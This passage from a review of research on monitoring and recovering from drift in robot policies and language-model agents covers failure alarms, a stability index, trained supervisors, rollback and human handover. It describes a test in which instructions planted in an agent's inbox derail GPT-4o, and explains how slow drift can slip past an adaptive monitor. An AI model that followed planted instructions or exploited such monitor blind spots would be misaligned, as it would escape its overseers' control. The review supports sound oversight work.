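An accurate alarm is of little use if it comes too late. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the full state of simulated robots at regular points and tried different responses from each one. Of 66 failures by one policy, only 14 contained any point from which carrying on would have succeeded at least half the time. A scripted recovery, in which the robot pauses, lets go if necessary and pulls back before the policy resumes, raised this number to 33. In those 33 runs, the last point from which recovery would have succeeded at least half the time came at a median of step 64 of 220. A monitor that raised an alarm when the gripper stopped moving caught 88 per cent of failures, but on average at step 133.

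Stopping a hopeless run still saves time, but the monitor's false alarms outweighed the savings. The researchers set the cost of resetting the scene at 1 and the cost of a typical successful run at 0.1. On that scale, stopping at step 133 instead of 220 saves 0.09, while a false alarm adds about 1.24 because it forces a reset and a new attempt. The monitor therefore needs about 14 correct alarms to offset each false one. Since only 14 per cent of runs failed, it could stop at most 1.0 per cent of the successful runs and still break even. It stopped 7.3 per cent, which raised the cost per completed task from 0.30 to about 0.38.

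Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step could tolerate false alarms in only 2.0 to 3.3 per cent of successful runs. None of the tested monitors clearly beat never intervening on the two main sets of tasks. One SAFE-type detector, with its threshold set for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, had a rate of 26.5 per cent on tasks it hadn't seen.

These figures depend on the assumption that a failing robot only wastes time. If it can break something, stopping early is worth much more. Alarms are also more likely to be worth acting on when failures are common. On a weakened policy that failed in 34 per cent of runs, a SAFE-type monitor did reduce costs. Using the scripted recovery instead of a reset cut the extra cost of acting on alarms by a factor of 3 to 13.

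### Signals for language-model agents

In *Agent Drift*, Abhishek Rath proposes the Agent Stability Index, which combines twelve measures of an agent system's behaviour in four weighted groups: response consistency (0.30), tool use (0.25), coordination between agents (0.25), and a group that includes errors and human corrections (0.20). The baseline is the system's first 20 interactions. The index triggers an alarm when it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

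All the published results come from 847 simulated workflows with no real agents. Drift lowered task success from 87.3 to 50.6 per cent, and three countermeasures together removed 81.5 per cent of the drift. These numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they can't show how often real agents drift or whether the index would detect it. The weights also make the index insensitive. If tool use became completely unrecognisable while everything else stayed perfect, the index would fall to exactly 0.75, which doesn't trigger the alarm. The index would also count a system as stable if it had worked badly from the beginning.

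Lee proposes a simpler monitor that uses other models' successful runs as the reference. When a run is three-quarters complete, the monitor compares the tools the run has used with those that most successful runs used, and restarts the least typical third of runs. Lee estimates from existing records, without having restarted any runs, that this would raise the success rate of the restarted runs from 44.9 to 53.7 per cent.

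The calculation assumes that a restarted run would follow the usual path as closely as the successful runs did. Lee calls this conservative, but a restart can also go like one of the failed runs. The sample contains only cases where the same model both succeeded and failed at a task, and about 49 per cent of its runs succeeded. If a restart is simply another random attempt, the gain would be closer to 4 or 5 points. An operator also can't tell in advance which tasks belong in this sample. Most model-task pairs in the full data never succeeded, and restarting those would mostly waste computation. Lee suggests testing the idea by copying runs at the three-quarter point and intervening in only one copy of each.

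### A trained supervisor

Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, intervened in real runs. Their supervisor is a language model that monitors a search agent as it answers questions. After each step, the supervisor estimates, with little computation, whether an intervention would matter, based on the probabilities it assigns to the words "yes" and "no". It reasons at length and writes an instruction to the agent only if the estimate is high enough.

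To train the supervisor without changing the search agent, the researchers returned to points partway through earlier runs and continued from each one several times, with different instructions and with none. The lightweight check learned to identify the points where intervening changed the final result most, and the slower part learned which instructions improved it.

On seven sets of questions, the trained supervisor raised the average score from 42.7 to 49.4 with 0.93 interventions per task, while an untrained one added only 1.8 points. The trained supervisor also raised the scores of three agents it hadn't encountered in training by 6 to 16 points. In a team of five agents, the untrained supervisor lowered the score by 7.1 points and increased the number of turns from 9 to 24 when it intervened at every handover between agents. The trained supervisor raised the team's score by 5.3 points.

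It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from correcting drift. The runs lasted only about six turns, and the researchers measured the quality of the answers, not drift. The supervisor was also a stronger model than the agent, so some of the improvement may have come from its help with the questions. However, with similar training, the same model raised scores by only about 3 points when it planned the task in advance and 2 when it checked the result at the end. Intervening during the run therefore seems to have had a benefit of its own.

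### Where the drift began and what kind it is

Undoing drift requires identifying when it started. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) defines the drift onset as the step from which a run no longer matches any acceptable way of doing the task, having matched one until then. An operation is irreversible if the agent cannot restore the previous state with the actions and information available to it at recovery time. By this definition, overwriting a phone number is irreversible if nobody recorded the old one, even though the software has a command for changing numbers.

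One recovery system starts from the point where drift is suspected to have begun and works backwards, judging each step until it finds several in a row that fit the task. It also lists any changes the agent made to the outside world. If the agent only read information, the system removes the drifted steps from the history and lets the agent continue from there. If the agent changed anything, the system refers the case to a person.

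In a test on 40 AppWorld tasks, the researchers planted an instruction to do a different task. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed 35.3 per cent of its tasks without the planted instruction, none with it, and 27.5 per cent with it when a small trained recovery model was added. In a second setting, the instruction stayed somewhere the agent would read again, such as its inbox, so the recovery model also had to warn the agent about it. GPT-4o then completed 35.0 per cent, compared with 42.5 per cent undisturbed. The weaker GPT-4o mini completed only 7.5 per cent, compared with 20.0 per cent undisturbed, because it often failed to use the warning.

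These tests don't show that the system can detect drift by itself, because an outside source supplied the suspected onset. A planted instruction also causes an abrupt change, which is easier to locate than a gradual one. El Hamraoui and colleagues didn't test the whole process on runs in which the drifting agent had changed something.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of drift that need different repairs. In commitment drift, the intention disappears from the information the agent is working with, so an agent that should take the red key to the door might forget about the key altogether. In binding drift, the goal and the object are both still present, but the agent has lost the link between them and might pick up the blue key instead.

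In Arjmandi's instrument for a game-playing agent, ordinary software stores the plan and connects goals to objects, and either function can be switched off. When plan storage was switched off, the rate at which the agent abandoned the plan rose from 0.00 to 1.00, while binding errors stayed at 0.00. The high abandonment rate is unsurprising, because the agent was measured against a plan that the software worked out in the background and never showed it. Switching off the link between goals and objects had no effect on binding errors, because other software still checked where every action landed. The experiment used one game with three runs per condition, and the abandonment rate could be calculated in only two of the runs without a stored plan.

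The agent completed no levels in any of the 52 runs on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games, so the instrument has not been shown to help agents complete tasks. A faulty monitor can also make an agent appear to drift. Arjmandi found a bug that had done this in one run by assigning 96 clicks to the wrong objects.

### Reminder, rollback, restart or handover

| Response | Main cost | What it can't undo |
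|---|---|---|
| Reminder of the goal | A short message and the check that triggers it | Earlier actions, and errors still in the history |
| Rollback of the history | Repeating the removed steps | Changes to files, accounts or objects |
| Restart | Repeating the whole run, and resetting the scene for a robot | The same outside changes |
| Handover to a person | Delay and the person's attention | Irreversible actions, including any taken before the person responds |

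A reminder takes the least work, and goal reminders had some success in the short conversations discussed earlier. But if the agent has built a faulty table, it will still use that table after the reminder. Rollback removes misleading text, which should help when an agent is imitating its own mistakes. But it can also remove the record of what the agent has done, so an agent that has already paid an invoice may pay it again. A restart carries the same risk for the entire run, so the software should keep a log of the agent's changes to outside systems that neither a rollback nor a restart erases.

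A person can judge whether a payment was wrong and call the bank, but may still be unable to recover the money. El Hamraoui and colleagues send every outside change to a person, which is cautious but could overwhelm the staff on tasks that consist mostly of such changes. The researchers plan to let the software reverse what it safely can, leaving only irreversible operations for people.

### When a change in behaviour is justified

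A monitor can also penalise an agent for adapting sensibly. If a user uploads a database halfway through a task, the agent should stop searching the web and use the database, but a monitor that tracks tool use would register a sudden change. In the game-building experiment, most of the work that departed from the original plan still served the goal. Lee also acknowledges that a task may have several equally good routes, and that the consensus set of tools may include only the tools those routes share.

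*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) recommends detecting changes in behaviour and judging them in separate steps. Testers first run the same system many times with the same memory and tools to learn how much its behaviour normally varies. When a later run falls outside that range, they trace which memory, tool or message was involved before deciding whether the change was justified. Logs alone can't establish the cause, but testers can replay the run with one item of memory altered and see whether the behaviour changes. This requires a record of where each item came from, which deployed systems rarely keep.

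Letting the reference follow the agent's recent behaviour would reduce false alarms, but it could also hide slow drift. Suppose a monitor compares each block of 50 steps with the previous block and raises an alarm when the violation rate rises by five percentage points. If the rate rises by one point per block, it can go from 5 to 25 per cent in 1,000 steps without an alarm. A fixed reference would catch this drift, but it would also flag every change the user had asked for. It is safer to update the reference only when someone with authority over the task approves the change, and to keep the original for comparison.
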